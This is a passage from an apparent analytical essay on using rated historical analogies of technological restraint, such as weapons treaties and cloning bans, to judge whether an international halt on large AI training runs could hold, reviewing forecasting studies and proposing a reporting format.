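To apply the formula to the cases in the table, we count restraint as having held if it has lasted at least ten years and scores at least 2 for compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention scores 1 for compliance, so it counts as a failure, with the Soviet breach's weight of 0.8. The other four cases held, with a total weight of 0.85. The unweighted rate is 80%, and the weighted rate is 0.85 / 1.65, or 52%. Without the Soviet breach, the weighted rate would be 100%. We chose the cases to illustrate the scoring, so neither 52% nor 80% is a base rate.

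### Do rated analogies improve forecasts?

Weighting past cases by similarity needs testing on questions with known answers. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, gave experts disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over water. The experts had to choose among three to six possible outcomes. Some used their unaided judgement. Others listed similar conflicts, rated each from 0 to 10 for similarity and matched its outcome to one of the options. The researchers then used fixed rules to turn these ratings into forecasts.

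| Method | Correct forecasts, averaged across the conflicts |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
| Unaided judgement | 32% |
| Experts' own forecasts after rating analogies | 42% |
| Outcome of the expert's most similar analogy | 46% |
| Outcome with the highest total similarity rating across all analogies | 39% |

*Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), the journal version, also reports the 46% and 32%. Forecasting from the most similar analogy was more accurate than unaided judgement in seven of the eight conflicts. It was also more accurate than the experts' own forecasts, partly because experts sometimes ignored their analogies. In the 22 cases where they did, they were right 25% of the time, while forecasting from the most similar analogy would have been right 45% of the time.

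This is encouraging for rating cases, but less so for the weighted rate. The experiment's closest equivalent to the weighted rate, adding up similarity across all the analogies, did worse than relying on the single best match. Green and Armstrong had chosen the best-match rule before testing the others, so they didn't select it based on the results. It is sensible to report the most transferable case alongside the weighted rate, and to choose any rule for combining scores before seeing them.

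Accuracy rose to 60% when experts had at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one, which suggests recruiting former treaty negotiators and weapons inspectors as raters. But the 60% rests on only 23 forecasts, and Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to methods at random. General experience in conflict management didn't help, and people with five or more years of it did slightly worse than the rest. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that in a related study, 68 high-confidence forecasts were 28% accurate, while 35 low-confidence ones were 41% accurate. It also mentions an earlier finding that role-playing a conflict cut forecasting errors by 47%, so acting out negotiations over an AI halt might be worth trying too.

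A later test is weaker than it first appears. Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, asked business students how fully a disguised space mission had met its objectives. There were five options, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Unaided students were right 23% of the time, students using analogies 27%, and groups who discussed their analogies 57%. The first two figures are hardly better than guessing. The 57% would fit four groups out of seven being right, but the study describes eight groups. Their members had also been asked about the same mission days earlier. Collaboration didn't help in Green and Armstrong's experiment.

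Litsiou and colleagues also cite a review in which structured analogies reduced errors by an average of 40% across ten comparisons. Armstrong and Green wrote that review, so it isn't an independent check on their method.

Some evidence supports using a larger set of cases. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) reports two tests. In a study of private-equity investments, a reference class of similar deals worked better than a few analogies familiar to the decision-maker. The other test was about forecasting film revenues. According to McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'*, people saw only a poster and a line or two of description, then rated how similar the film was to 40 others. Forecasts that used these ratings beat standard regression models.

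The film result seems to conflict with Green and Armstrong's finding that one close analogy beat a pool, but this may be because the cases differ. Films earn money in much the same way, and many have known revenues, while the experts' conflicts were few and varied. Cases of technological restraint are more like the conflicts, so the film result offers limited support for weighting them.

A structured method also doesn't protect a rater from a slanted question. Green and Armstrong later applied theirs to what they called the "alarm" over man-made global warming. The statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach but found the execution "disturbingly flawed" (Gelman (2013), *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*). Calling the subject an alarm invites people to think of false alarms. Similarly, asking for examples of "technological panic" will produce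 a different list from asking for examples of "responsible restraint".

### Small samples and connected cases

Even without weights, four cases are too few to estimate precisely how often restraint holds. If it held in two of four independent, randomly chosen cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 7% to 93%. With 20 of 40, the interval would still be 34% to 66%. Historical cases of restraint are neither randomly chosen nor independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

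Cases may overlap, influence each other or share a cause. Sweden and Kazakhstan both joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so counting them alongside the treaty would count some of the same restraint twice. Bans on cloning and on heritable genome editing draw on similar moral objections. A standard approximation shows how much this matters. If n cases have an average correlation of r, they are worth about

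n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent cases. Ten cases with a correlation of 0.2 are therefore worth between three and four. Nobody knows the correlation between cases of restraint, but a rater can group connected cases and see what changes. Suppose that the two failures in the four-case example were export controls by the same government, one copied from the other. If we treat them as a single case with a weight of 0.65, the rate rises from 28% to 43%.

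Later actors may also learn from earlier failures. International nuclear inspectors gained broader powers after they missed Iraq's secret programme, so inspections before and after 1991 are not repeated trials of the same thing. A table that treats them alike may understate the chances of a new agreement whose negotiators have studied the old ones.

### A format for reporting the result

A report should let readers repeat the calculation and see which judgements drive it. This example uses the five international cases above.

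| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Form of restraint and date | A ten-year ban by the United States and China on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, with inspections, as of October 2026 |
| How the cases were chosen | By hand, to illustrate the method, so the result is not a base rate |
| What counts as success | At least ten years of restraint and at least 2 for compliance |
| Unweighted result | 4 of 5 cases held |
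| Weighted result | 52%, with a total weight of 1.65 out of a possible 5 |
| Changing one score | 47% if the Non-Proliferation Treaty's transferability falls to 0.15; 59% if inspections that both sides trust reduce the Soviet breach's to 0.6 |
| Grouping connected cases | 44% if cloning and genome editing count as one case with their average weight |
| Leaving out one case | 100% without the Soviet breach |
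| Most transferable case | The Soviet breach, at 0.8: nobody inspected, forbidden work looked like permitted work, and each side suspected the other |
| Barriers outside the formula | Commercial demand, better algorithms, and the lasting strategic value of further AI progress |
| Raters | One, so agreement is unknown |
| Evidence that would change the result | Soviet records of when and why leaders decided to cheat; a successful trial of data-centre inspections |
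| Conclusion | Long international bans have held, mostly where members gave up little. The case most like an AI halt failed, and it had no inspections. These cases do not give a probability that an AI halt would succeed. |
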